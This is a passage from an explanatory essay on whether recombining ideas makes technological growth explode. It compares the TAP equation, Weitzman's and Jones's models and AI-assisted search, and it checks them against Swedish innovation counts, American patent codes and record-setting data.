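In the version of the equation that Koppl and colleagues use, goods never disappear and P never reaches zero. The number of goods can only rise, so an eventual explosion follows from the assumptions. But real societies lose technologies. Tasmanians lost the ability to build boats after rising seas cut them off from Australia, and medieval builders could no longer make Roman concrete. When a model includes losses, early extinction becomes possible, as in the simulations by Steel and colleagues.

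Koppl and colleagues consider one force that works against innovation, which they call "grabbing". In a story by the Roman writer Petronius, a craftsman shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass, and the emperor has him killed because the invention would make gold worthless. They treat such behaviour as a reduction in P and argue that even a very low P eventually leads to takeoff.

That reply leaves unexplained most of what a historian wants to know. The time to the explosion is almost inversely proportional to P. If bad institutions had halved P from AD 1 onwards, a takeoff due around 1800 would have come around 3600. A special cause that doubled P would have brought it forward to about AD 900. So even if the model is right that takeoff was bound to happen, institutions could still have determined whether it happened around 1800 or many centuries later. *Institutional diversity and innovative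 recombination*, a reply to the book, similarly argues that institutions affect both how much people recombine and which combinations they make.

Diamond's comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. In the year 1000, China had more people and better technology than England, yet the Industrial Revolution began in England. North and South Korea had the same technology and culture when they separated in 1945, and South Korea has since become far richer and more inventive. The Chinese case has many possible explanations, and the TAP equation doesn't predict where takeoff begins because it describes the world as a whole. Korea is harder to dismiss because it is close to a natural experiment. If two societies with the same starting goods diverge so far within a lifetime, the success rate of human tinkering can't be constant.

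He also objects that the model leaves out inventors and entrepreneurs. John Fitch ran a working steamboat on the Delaware River for a summer but couldn't raise the money to keep it in service, and Robert Fulton succeeded later. Josiah Wedgwood developed better pottery in eighteenth-century England, then had to campaign for a new road and a canal because rough roads broke his goods. These cases show that a new good doesn't enter the economy just because its components exist. But they don't refute a constant average rate, which could hold across thousands of inventors even if each of them struggled. The objection becomes serious if the number of inventors and entrepreneurs, or their chance of success, changes over time.

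### A rival explanation with data

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that something of this kind did change in the eighteenth century. He distinguishes knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to make and do things. In earlier centuries, waves of invention soon died out. During the Enlightenment, according to Mokyr, the two kinds of knowledge began to make each other more productive, and technological progress became self-sustaining.

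*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth* (Koschnick 2026, first posted in December 2025) tests this on about 300,000 English book titles and short patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles of the time averaged 55 words and worked as abstracts. Koschnick used a language model trained on historical text to compare each title with earlier and later works and estimate how innovative it was and how much it drew on the other kind of knowledge. He then tested whether titles that borrowed more were also more innovative than others in the same field and year.

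In the early 1600s, the relationship was neutral or negative. It gradually rose and became positive around 1740, a few decades before industrial growth took hold. Borrowing from 14 unrelated fields, including poetry and drama, had no such effect. The result also held when another language model rewrote every title in a simpler style, so changing fashions in prose are an unlikely explanation.

This is a problem for the assumption of fixed success rates. In the TAP equation, more goods mean more combinations to try, but each combination is as likely to work in 1600 as in 1800. Koschnick's measure is closer to the success rate itself, and it changed sign. But his evidence is a correlation between texts from one country. It doesn't measure how much knowledge people produced, and it can't show that the feedback was strong enough to cause the Industrial Revolution. It also doesn't settle why the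 relationship turned positive. Koschnick finds that fellows of the Royal Society and university-educated authors were more likely to draw on other fields, and that precise measurement helped make theory useful in practice. Both findings favour Mokyr's special cause. A larger stock of ideas worth borrowing could also have contributed, in which case accumulation would be part of the explanation.

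## Recombination when search is limited

The TAP equation assumes that trying out a combination takes no resources. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman 1998) assumes that each trial does, and growth in its model settles into a steady exponential rate instead of exploding. Weitzman compared inventors to an agricultural research station that breeds new plants by crossing old ones. A station with 300 varieties can choose among 44,850 crosses but has room to grow only some of them. Weitzman argued that potential ideas will always be abundant in the long run, so growth depends on how fast people can turn them into usable ones.

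### When testing becomes the limit

The economist Matt Clancy works through an example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. An economy has 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. Testing a pair costs $1 million, and 1% of pairs turn out to be viable, so testing them all adds 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form another 6,076 pairs that nobody has tested, and the process repeats. The economy produces $21 trillion a year, as the United States did in 2020. Rounding down the number of new ideas in each round gives the following figures:

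| Round | Ideas | Untested pairs | Cost of testing them all | Share of a year's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion | 0.02% |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion | 0.03% |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion | 0.05% |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion | 0.13% |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion | 7.5% |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | $153 trillion | 730% |

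The economy can afford every test through round 5, and growth accelerates, with the stock of ideas rising by 40% in round 1 and by 840% in round 5. In round 6, testing every pair would cost more than seven years of total output. From then on, the research budget determines how many new ideas the economy gets, and extra pairs make no difference. A new idea costs $100 million on average (100 tests at $1 million each). If 10% of output goes to research and each new idea adds $20 million a year to output, the economy grows by 2% a year.

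Weitzman's own model makes this change gradually. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate it in continuous time. Let A be the number of ideas, H the number of new pairs that become available per year, and R the research budget. The chance π that a pair succeeds depends on how much researchers spend on it, and each extra dollar helps less than the one before. New ideas then arrive at the rate

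dA/dt = H·π(R/H)

When pairs are scarce, researchers pour money into each one and get little for the last dollar. As H grows, spending per pair approaches zero, and π(R/H) approaches π′(0)·R/H, where π′(0) is the extra chance of success from the first dollar. H then cancels out:

dA/dt → π′(0)·R

The cost of a new idea therefore falls towards a minimum of 1/π′(0) and stays there.

Growth is exponential after this point only if that cost stays constant and output rises in proportion to the number of ideas. Weitzman also considered what happens if the cost changes. According to Clancy, growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine, and can reach a singularity if they become easier.

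Tsur and Zemel hold the size of the workforce constant. In their equations, more workers produce more output from the same ideas, which increases the research budget. If the workforce grew, the growth rate would therefore keep rising, even with limited search. But in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) cite figures showing that American TFP growth fell from 1.89% a year in 1920–1970 to 0.40% in 2004–2014, although the number of researchers grew exponentially. In Weitzman's terms, ideas must have become more expensive.

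Tsur and Zemel also let people choose how much to spend on research. Long-run growth is then

g = (r − ρ)/σ

where r is the return on capital, ρ is people's impatience, and σ is their dislike of uneven consumption over time. The return depends on the cost of an idea. Suppose it is 6%, impatience is 2% and σ is 2, which gives growth of 2% a year. If capital earns a third of income, doubling the cost of an idea cuts growth to 0.9%, and raising it about fivefold ends growth altogether. Halving the cost raises growth to 3.8%. In this model, cheaper search therefore permanently raises the growth rate, but growth remains exponential.

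### The best of 2^N recipes

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) measures technology by the quality of the best idea so far, whereas Weitzman counts ideas as either useful or useless. Jones's measure reflects cases like the light bulb, which mattered mainly because it was better than the candle, not because it added a second source of light. He treats ideas as recipes made from a set of ingredients and gives each recipe a productivity drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

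Suppose researchers have evaluated K recipes, and the best has productivity Z. The chance that the next recipe beats it is about 1 in K, just as the chance that today's temperature sets a record after K days of measurements is about 1 in K. This holds for any continuous distribution. Z is therefore typically near the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/K:

P(draw > Z) ≈ 1/K

With an exponential tail, the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^(−x). Setting this equal to 1/K gives

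Z ≈ ln K

so a thousand times as many recipes add only about 6.9 to the best one. But recipes multiply quickly. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are K = 2^N recipes, and

Z ≈ N·ln 2 ≈ 0.69·N

The logarithm cancels the combinatorial explosion, so productivity is proportional to the number of ingredients. If that number grows by 2% a year, so does productivity.

Now suppose that the chance of exceeding x is x^(−3). This is a Pareto tail with index 3, and it makes extremely good recipes much more common. The best recipe then has productivity

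Z ≈ K^(1/3) = 2^(N/3)

Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes and twenty give about a million. With the exponential tail, the best recipe improves from 6.9 to 13.9, so it doubles. With the Pareto tail, it improves tenfold, from 10 to 102. The same calculation for other distributions in Jones's paper gives:

| Distribution of quality | Best with 10 ingredients | With 20 | With 40 | Productivity when N grows exponentially |
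| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gompertz | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 | linear |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.0 | exponential, at half the rate of N |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.9 | 27.7 | exponential, at the same rate as N |
| Lognormal | 22 | 117 | 1,150 | super-exponential |
| Pareto, index 3 | 10 | 102 | 10,300 | super-exponential |

Whether growth accelerates depends on how common extremely good recipes are. Growth is exponential if recipe quality is normally distributed and super-exponential if it is lognormally distributed. Even with a Pareto distribution, if N grows at a constant rate, productivity follows a double exponential, which has no finite-time singularity. A singularity could occur only if better technology made N grow faster.

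Jones rules this out through his equation for new ingredients:

dN/dt = a·R^λ·N^φ, with φ < 1

R is now the number of researchers, a is a constant, and λ below 1 means researchers partly duplicate each other's work. In the long run, N grows at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of R, and R grows with population. New recipes can become ingredients, as in the TAP equation, but their number does not determine how fast N grows. If the number of researchers stopped rising, growth would gradually fall to zero, despite the huge number of untried combinations.

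If K grew exponentially instead of as 2^N, an exponential tail would make productivity grow linearly, which is the pattern Philippon and his co-authors find in American TFP. This match shows that linear productivity growth is compatible with a rapidly growing number of trials, but not that inventors search this way.

### Patents as evidence about the tail

Jones tests his model against an earlier one by Samuel Kortum, in which the number of draws grows exponentially and the tail is Pareto. A recipe counts as a patent if it beats the best so far. If there have been K recipes, each new one has about a 1 in K chance of being the best, so the number of patents per year is about the number of new recipes divided by K. This ratio is constant in Kortum's model, but in Jones's it is proportional to the number of new ingredients per year, which rises with the number of researchers.

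The US patent office granted about 40,000 patents to American inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model predicts. By 2019 the number was 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model this rise in patents would have made the economy grow eight times as fast. Academic publications have also grown by 3.3–4.4% a year since 1970.

The shape of the tail can't be inferred from patent counts alone, because the 1 in K chance is the same for every distribution. A rising count means that K grows faster than exponentially. With a Pareto tail, such fast growth in K would have made productivity growth accelerate, which didn't happen. The argument for a thin tail therefore depends on both the rise in patents and the lack of acceleration, and it fails if the rise came from changes in law. To reduce that problem, Jones uses a count of "breakthrough"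 patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. This count rose more than twentyfold during the twentieth century, but less smoothly than Jones's model predicts. It was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002.

Thin tails can also steadily reduce firms' incentive to innovate. With an exponential tail, the average gap between the best and second-best recipes stays the same while both improve, so the gap shrinks as a percentage. If firms can charge only for that advantage, their profit margins shrink too. Jones finds that steady growth would still be the best outcome for society, but an ordinary market version of his model probably wouldn't produce it.

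### Can anyone search 2^N recipes?

With 266 ingredients, there are about as many recipes as atoms in the observable universe. The American patent system has more than 150,000 detailed technology classes, which allow about 10^45,000 combinations. Researchers can't test these one by one. Clancy points out that if each test used resources, Jones's result would no longer hold. Resources can grow exponentially, but the number of tests required grows much faster, so progress would slow.

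Jones replies that people can dismiss most combinations at a glance. He recalls the economist George Akerlof's remark that most are like "chicken ice cream". Chess grandmasters often find the best move among an enormous number of possible lines, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never entered his mind. Only promising combinations need real work, and in the simplest version of Jones's model, the number of these per researcher stays constant.

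This reply fits poorly with another of his assumptions, that the quality of each recipe is independent of the others. A grandmaster can ignore most lines because similar positions tend to have similar values. If recipes were independent, people could learn nothing about one from experience with another, and they would need some other quick way to judge quality. Jones leaves correlated recipes for future work. Correlation would make it easier to explain how people screen recipes quickly, but it would also mean that 2^N recipes amount to far fewer independent draws.

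Suppose instead that screening is impossible, every test costs the same, and a fixed share of output pays for tests. If population is constant and output is proportional to the productivity of the best recipe, the number of tests per year is proportional to Z:

dK/dt ∝ Z

If the quality of recipes has an exponential tail, productivity then grows only as the logarithm of time. With a Pareto tail of index 3, it grows as the square root of time, which is faster but still slower than linear. Growth is exponential only if the index is 1, and hyperbolic only if it is below 1. An index of 1 or less is extreme, because the average quality of a recipe would be infinite.

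Clancy suggests that a fat tail could generate the resources needed to keep searching, but a tail with an index of 3 could not. Going from 20 to 40 ingredients requires about a million times as many tests but makes the best recipe only about a hundred times better.

Weitzman gets exponential growth from costly testing by assuming that the success rate is constant and that ideas are equally useful. Jones assumes that testing is nearly free and gets exponential growth because ideas become harder to improve on. If testing is costly and improvements also get harder to find, growth is slower than exponential unless the distribution of idea quality has a very fat tail.

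### AI as a way to predict good combinations

AI could improve screening. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of Atomwise, whose software predicts which molecules could work as drugs so that chemists can test the best candidates first. In their model, a researcher has access to A^φ of the A ideas that exist, with φ between 0 and 1, so the share each researcher can use shrinks as knowledge grows. If φ = 0.5, a researcher can use 10 ideas when 100 exist and 20 when 400 exist.

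Ten accessible ideas form 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. If Z now stands for the number of combinations, a researcher's discoveries per year are

c·(Z^θ − 1)/θ

where c is general research productivity and θ measures how well researchers can exploit a growing number of combinations. When θ is zero, the formula becomes c·ln Z. Setting c to 1 gives:

| θ | Discoveries with 10 accessible ideas | With 20 accessible ideas |
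| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 2,046 |
| 1 | 1,023 | about 1 million |

The first row is the same as for Jones's exponential tail, because both depend on the logarithm of the number of combinations. When θ is above zero, researchers also discover more together than separately. With θ = 0.1, two researchers who each know 10 ideas the other doesn't make 20 discoveries a year separately and 30 together.

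AI can affect this economy in several ways:

- Better search engines for existing knowledge raise φ. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and they don't duplicate each other's work, long-run growth is 1%/(1 − φ). Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts it from 2% to 2.5%.
- Tools that raise c make growth faster for a while, then it returns to its old rate. The gain in the level of knowledge is permanent. With φ = 0.5, doubling c eventually gives four times as much knowledge as there would otherwise have been.
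- A temporary rise in θ also gives a burst of growth and a higher level of knowledge.
- If θ stays above zero forever, growth eventually explodes, however small θ is.

With φ = 0.5, θ = 0.1 and a constant number of researchers, the growth rate falls until about 530 ideas exist. Then it rises without limit, and the stock of ideas reaches infinity at a finite date. With θ = 0.01, the turning point comes at about 53,000 ideas. An economy's growth could therefore slow for a long time before it explodes.

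Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by assuming that θ falls to zero as knowledge grows. They argue that the number of combinations must eventually overwhelm any search tool. That is plausible for a tool that examines combinations one by one, but less clearly true of one that learns which features make a combination work. They also say they find the assumption appealing because unlimited growth would make the model break down. Their model therefore rules out an explosion by assumption.

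### Does cheap search bring the explosion back?

Cheaper tests could also return an economy to the idea-limited regime, in which it can afford to test everything. In Clancy's example, if the price of a test falls from $1 million to $1,000, testing all 153 million pairs in round 6 costs $153 billion, less than 1% of output. But those tests produce 1.5 million new ideas, which leaves about 1.2 trillion untested pairs in round 7. Testing them would cost 57 times US output in 2020. A thousandfold price cut therefore allows one more round of acceleration, or two if output rises as fast as the number of ideas.

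A single cut in the price of a test, however large, can't restore the explosion permanently. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of ideas, while output in this example grows at most in proportion to the number of ideas. To stay in the idea-limited regime, the price of a test would have to halve each time the number of ideas doubled. A tool that improves through the ideas it helps to find might lower the price this quickly for a time, but the price of physical experiments is harder to cut. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, find that better predictions shorten the search and make success more likely, but that much of the gain may be lost without large investments in testing capacity.

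Their latest extension, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divides research into four stages: choosing a question, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them. The overall productivity of research, ω, is the product of productivity at each stage, and with S scientists

dA/dt = ω·A·S

Since A now has an exponent of 1, the growth rate is ω·S, and a lasting doubling of ω doubles growth permanently. In the 2017 model, where the exponent was φ, a similar gain in c raised only the level. This difference comes entirely from the exponent, which neither paper estimates. Multiplying the stages also favors a large estimate of AI's effect, because making design ten times more productive makes research as a whole ten times more productive, even if testing is slow.

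In a footnote, Agrawal and colleagues call it "trivial" to produce explosive growth in models of combinatorial search. They consider only changes from one steady growth rate to another and would regard a rise from 2% to 4% a year as transformational. They also assume that AI will lack human-level judgement across the full range of scientific tasks for about ten years.

### Which combinations researchers choose

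The models so far cover how many combinations researchers can search, but not which ones they will want to try. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) let firms choose how different the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but bring larger advances. AI helps most with these, which encourages firms to try them. But it also helps competitors, so a successful inventor has less time to profit before someone else does better. Under some conditions, firms aim for more distant combinations as AI takes over the first research tasks, then choose safer ones as it takes over more. Growth may continue to rise because innovations come more often, but in one simulation it eventually falls.

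The order is reversed in two models by Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues review. Moderately capable AI makes it easier to fill gaps in well-understood fields, so scientists do more incremental work. Only very capable AI moves them towards novel research. Even then, growth can slow, because researchers spread out and leave knowledge less connected.

The evidence on this point is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hao and co-authors that covered scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. In it, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. Hill and Stein (2026) found that after the release of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes, basic research increased most on proteins whose structures had been unavailable. The results may differ because AlphaFold2 supplied information where there had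 been none, whereas many other AI tools work best in fields that already have plenty of data.

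## What counts of actual innovations show

If technology grows through unlimited recombination, as in the TAP equation, inventors with twice as many past innovations to draw on should make new ones more than twice as fast. Counts of innovations test this prediction more directly than output does. The most useful count is in Taalbi's *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible* (2022; journal version 2025), which follows 3,086 Swedish innovations by 1,493 organisations from 1908 to 2016. For each organisation, Taalbi compares the number of innovations in a year with the number it had already made.

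### Innovations from trade journals

The innovations come from articles in two Swedish engineering journals, *Teknisk Tidskrift* (later *Ny Teknik*) and *Verkstäderna*. Taalbi used only edited articles, typically by journalists with some expertise in the field, and left out advertisements and lists based on press releases. The data include each innovation's product category and the year it reached the market. Counting innovations that reached the market avoids a weakness of patent counts, since firms patent many things they never sell.

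The two journals reported 54 of the 71 major engineering innovations on one independent list and 40 of the 49 on another. They tend to miss specialised machinery, such as equipment for paper mills, and new processes that firms use only in their own factories. Taalbi treats companies that later merged as one organisation for the whole period, so Volvo's past innovations include those of the once independent makers of its marine engines and tractors.

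### What unlimited search predicts

Let k be the number of innovations a firm has made, and D the number of product types among them. If the firm combines λ types at a time, it can form roughly D^λ combinations. In Taalbi's model, each combination offers ν openings for new types of product and ρ·k/D openings for variations on existing types, where k/D is the average number of innovations per type. The firm therefore innovates at the rate

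dk/dt = (ν + ρ·k/D)·D^λ

As k/D rises, variations come to outnumber new types, and the rate approaches ρ·k·D^(λ−1). If ν is smaller than ρ, D grows in proportion to k^(ν/ρ). Substituting this gives the prediction for a firm that can search all its combinations:

dk/dt ∝ k^(1+(ν/ρ)(λ−1))

The exponent is above 1 whenever firms combine two or more types. In Taalbi's data, ν/ρ is 0.587, so the exponent would be about 1.6 if firms combined two types at a time and about 2.8 if they combined four.

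With such exponents, one firm would eventually make nearly all the innovations, an outcome known as "winner takes all". If the exponent were 1.6, a firm with four times as many past innovations as its rival would make about nine times as many new ones, and its lead would keep growing. In Taalbi's data, however, the most innovative organisation made only about 160 of the 3,086 innovations, or 5%.

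Taalbi's explanation is that firms can't search everything they know. A firm keeps using some of its old areas of knowledge, drops others and adds new ones. If it keeps 80% of its areas from one period to the next, and a quarter of its current areas are new, the number of areas grows by about 7% per period (0.8/0.75). Taalbi assumes that these shares settle around long-run averages, so the number of areas a firm searches grows exponentially, and so does the number of innovations. This is close to Weitzman's argument that the capacity to search sets the pace, but here exponential growth follows directly from the assumption of steady shares, and the theory doesn't explain why a firm's search should expand at a steady rate.

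### An elasticity of almost exactly one

The elasticity of new to past innovations is the percentage by which new innovations rise when past ones rise by 1%. It is the exponent in the prediction above. Taalbi's main estimate is 0.997, with a standard error of 0.022, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.95 to 1.04.

An elasticity of 1 means exponential growth. According to the same regression, a firm launches about 0.019 new innovations a year for each past innovation. A firm with 50 past innovations launches about one a year, and a firm with 100 launches about two. Either firm's stock grows by about 2% a year and doubles in about 36 years. At the top of the elasticity's 95% range, growth would be hyperbolic, but a stock now growing by 2% a year would still be about 1,250 years from its singularity.

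Among firms with few past innovations, however, the exponent is about 1.5, close to the 1.6 that the formula gives for unlimited search among pairs. This fits the idea that a small firm can explore most of its combinations while a large one can't. The match is only suggestive, because the formula for D holds for large numbers of innovations.

The estimate near 1 also depends on how Taalbi groups the data. It comes from about 26,000 observations, each covering one firm in one year. When Taalbi instead averages across all firms with the same number of past innovations, the elasticity falls to 0.645, with a standard error of 0.123, which is clearly below 1. Controlling for how widely and deeply firms search raises it to 0.856, and adding the firm's age raises it to 1.024, but both estimates have standard errors of about 0.2. A larger dataset, from 15 journals between 1970 and 2016, shows the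 same contrast, with 0.970 in the yearly data and 0.697 in the averages. None of these estimates is clearly above 1.

Lasting differences between firms could also produce an elasticity of 1 without any feedback from past to new innovations. Suppose one firm launches one product a year and another launches ten. After 20 years they have launched 20 and 200, so the second firm has ten times as many past innovations and makes ten times as many new ones. The elasticity across the two firms is 1, although each firm's total grows linearly. Taalbi's regressions don't adjust for each firm's usual rate of innovation. If these differences were the whole explanation, older firms would make fewer new innovations for each past one. There is a clear sign of this in the averaged data but not in the yearly data.

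### From firms to the whole economy

Taalbi's main caveat is that the unit of analysis is the firm. If the number of firms or inventors rises, the economy as a whole could produce combinations that no existing firm would reach, and total innovation could grow super-exponentially. Taalbi conjectures that limits on growth would make such growth temporary, but doesn't test this.

If every existing firm adds 2% a year to its own stock of innovations, together they add 2% to the total, however many firms there are. Any acceleration would have to come from new firms. The first innovations of the 1,493 organisations make up 48% of all innovations in the dataset. Taalbi's result is good evidence against explosive growth inside firms, but it can't explain these first innovations, because the elasticity covers only firms that have already innovated.

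### Heaps' law and urns

The number of product types grows more slowly than the number of products. In Taalbi's data, the number of types in a firm's portfolio rises with the number of its innovations to the power 0.587. A firm with 10 innovations typically has about 4 types of product, and a firm with 100 has about 15. If the number of innovations at a firm grows by 2% a year, the number of types grows by about 1.2%.

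This pattern is called Heaps' law, after a similar one in texts. A book twice as long as another has more different words, but usually fewer than twice as many. Loreto, Servedio and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics on expanding spaces*, explain it with an urn of coloured balls, in which each colour stands for a kind of thing, such as a song or an invention. At each step:

- Draw a ball at random and put it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour.
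- If nobody has drawn that colour before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a brand-new colour.

The first rule makes familiar things more likely to recur. The second represents the adjacent possible, because each novelty brings others within reach. A first draw of a colour uses up one unseen colour and adds ν + 1, so after D novelties there are about ν·D unseen colours. After t draws, the chance that the next one is new is therefore about

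ν·D/(ρ·t + (ν + 1)·D)

If ρ is larger than ν, new colours become rarer over time, and D grows as t^(ν/ρ). With ρ = 10 and ν = 5, for example, a hundred times as many draws yield only ten times as many colours. If ν is larger than ρ, D grows in proportion to t. In an older urn model by Fred Hoppe, one novelty does not trigger another, and the number of colours grows only with the logarithm of t.

The urn model shows that the adjacent possible can expand without causing an explosion. Each novelty in the urn adds a fixed number of possibilities, whereas each new item in the TAP equation more than doubles them. The urn model also measures time in draws, so novelties can never outnumber draws. Growth per year could still be super-exponential, but only if people drew faster and faster, and the model doesn't specify how fast they draw.

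Tria, Loreto and their co-authors found the predicted patterns in Wikipedia edits, online tags, texts and people's choices of music. But Heaps' law is so common that it reveals little about its cause. Mazzolini, Agasso and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative routes to universal diversity scaling in component systems*, find it even in LEGO sets:

| What grows | Distinct things | Exponent | Effect of a tenfold rise in size |
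| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large LEGO sets | kinds of brick | 0.53 | 3.4 times as many |
| Books | words | 0.54 | 3.5 times as many |
| A Swedish firm's innovations | product types | 0.587 | 3.9 times as many |
| Bacterial genomes | families of protein parts | 0.62 | 4.2 times as many |
| Wikipedia articles | words | 0.74 | 5.5 times as many |
| Collections of online tags | tags | 0.78 | 6 times as many |

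Mazzolini and colleagues show that sampling from a fixed stock of components can produce the same law without any invention. When a few components are common and many are rare, a small sample contains mostly the common ones, and larger samples gradually pick up the rest. If a component's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of distinct components grows with the square root of the sample size. Taalbi's exponent of 0.587 therefore can't confirm that firms discover products through recombination. Sampling is a plausible alternative explanation because Taalbi's categories come from a fixed international list.

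### New combinations of old technologies in American patents

American patents cover a longer period and record combinations explicitly, through their technology codes. Code 505/160, for example, covers the use of high-temperature superconductors for measuring or testing. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) use these codes to study patents from 1790 to 2010 and find that 77% have at least two. The share with only one code has fallen from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12%.

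Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and distinct combinations of codes all grew exponentially at similar rates. After that, new codes became rare, but new combinations kept pace with patents. Over the whole period, about 60% of patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had.

Inventors had plenty of combinations to try. By the late nineteenth century there were about 150,000 codes, which form about 11 billion pairs. Even if each of the roughly 10 million American patents granted so far had introduced a different pair, together they would have used less than 0.1% of them. If growth depended only on the number of possible combinations, it would have been far faster. New combinations rise in step with patents, so their growth depends on how many patents inventors file. American inventors received about as many patents in 1985 as in 1915, so they would have found about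 as many new combinations too.

Inventors also don't pick combinations at random. If they did, they would hardly ever pick the same one twice, yet 40% of patents reuse an old combination. Youn and colleagues note that many possible combinations, such as an espresso-making toothbrush, would be useless. Some of the useful ones are partly predictable. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) treats the first appearance of two codes in the same patent as a step into the adjacent possible, and finds traces of such steps in the language of earlier documents. Taalbi finds that Swedish firms tend to move into products close to those they already make, although this closeness predicts entirely new types of product less well. The TAP equation uses a constant success rate, so it doesn't account for how inventors choose combinations.

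### Did new technologies really become rare?

The slowdown in new codes could come from the way the patent office keeps its records. When it introduces a code, it also adds that code to older patents that fit it. The nanotechnology class dates from 2004, but the earliest patent in it is from 1975. A count based on today's codes therefore dates many technologies to before anyone recognised them as separate.

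Lafond and Kim (2018), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, checked this by using old records to count the main classes that existed at each date. The number grew fairly steadily, by about 2.4 a year, from 145 in 1872 to 474 in 2016. When they instead counted how many of today's classes were needed for the patents granted up to each date, most classes seemed to appear in the nineteenth century, followed by a slowdown. The size of the distortion in Youn and colleagues' result is unknown because they used the finer codes, for which Lafond and Kim had no historical count.

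The historical count also follows Heaps' law, with an exponent of 0.378, so when the number of patents grows tenfold, the number of classes grows only 2.4-fold. Neither method shows new categories of technology appearing at an accelerating rate. The patent office added almost no classes during the last two million patents, but it was preparing to switch to another system, which may have discouraged it from adding more.

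Patent classes also exist partly for administrative convenience. In 1868 the patent office increased its classes from 22 to 36, partly to divide work fairly among its examiners. It once classified beer coolers and milk coolers separately, then combined them because they do the same thing. By 2015, 40% of the patents from 1976 had moved to a different main class.

### Records per attempt

Most counts give trivial and major improvements equal weight. Counting only records is stricter, because a new solution must beat every earlier one. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine fields. The tasks include raising the temperature at which materials superconduct, improving scores on AI benchmarks, winning data-science contests and driving faster in Formula 1.

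In all nine fields, the number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts but faster than its logarithm. Records would grow logarithmically if attempts were independent random draws, as in Jones's model of recipes. Real innovators do better than that because they build on the current best solution, but they set fewer records than they would if every attempt had the same chance of setting one.

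Yin and Wang reproduce this with a simple model in which a solution has many parts. An innovator sometimes starts from scratch, but otherwise tries to improve one part of the best existing solution. After succeeding, the innovator moves on to another part, where improvements are easier to find. Records therefore come in bursts, with long gaps between them, and their number after n attempts grows roughly as n/ln n. Between 1,000 and 1 million attempts, the number of records rises about 500-fold. It would double under purely random search and rise a thousandfold if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record.

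These results relate the number of records to the number of attempts, not to years. If attempts grow exponentially, the number of records in the model grows almost exponentially too, and it can grow super-exponentially only if the number of attempts does. The data cover only tasks with an agreed measure of success, so they leave out inventions that create a new task, such as the first car. They also don't show how large each improvement was.

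### Quality, law and the choice of what to count

A count can miss many innovations and still show the correct type of growth, provided it misses the same share each year. If the two Swedish journals always reported half of all innovations, Taalbi's growth rates would be unaffected. If their share fell from 80% to 40% over a century, true growth would be about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than measured. Such a drift is plausible, since a journal has limited space and its editors probably become more selective when there is more to report. Their standards for what is worth reporting may also change. Drift affects estimates of total growth more than comparisons between firms in the same year.

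Patents have changed in quality as well as number. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature review, includes a study by Funk and Owen-Smith of 2.9 million American patents from 1977 to 2005. They measured whether later inventors cited a patent without citing the older work it built on, and found that the average patent had become less disruptive. If so, the recent surge in patents overstates the growth of technology. But *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* links rising patent values to inventors moving further apart in search of new ideas, which also makes their inventions harder for others to build on. A modern patent may therefore be more valuable to its owner but less useful to later inventors. No single adjustment for quality can capture both changes, and recombination depends mainly on how useful patents are to later inventors.

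Changes in the law affect the early figures most. The United States stopped examining patents for novelty in 1793 and resumed only in 1836. Youn and colleagues note that inventors of the time rushed to patent technologies that already existed. Part of the exponential growth before 1870 may therefore reflect the spread of patenting rather than faster invention.

Historians can avoid trivial patents by listing only "basic" innovations, those that create or transform industries. But there are few of these in any year, and the number fluctuates. *Breaking the waves* tests whether they come in clusters and finds support only for the weakest version of the idea, that yearly counts vary more than a random process would produce. De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, fit yearly counts from 1764 to 1976 with several overlapping cycles, the longest lasting 61 years. The data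 cover only three and a half of the 61-year cycles, so it is hard to tell whether that cycle is real. If it is, three decades of increasingly frequent breakthroughs could be its rising half, before a decline.

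## How population growth and new ideas fed each other

Even if each firm or inventor innovates at a steady rate, total innovation can accelerate when the number of inventors rises. That number rose for most of history because better technology fed more people. Kremer turned this feedback loop into the main economic account of why growth sped up before 1950.

The loop relies on what economists call the nonrivalry of ideas: any number of people can use the same idea at once. Every farmer can use the same plough design, for example, even though only one at a time can use a particular plough. If a population doubles, it has twice as many potential inventors, and everyone can benefit from all of their ideas.

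### More people, more ideas, more people

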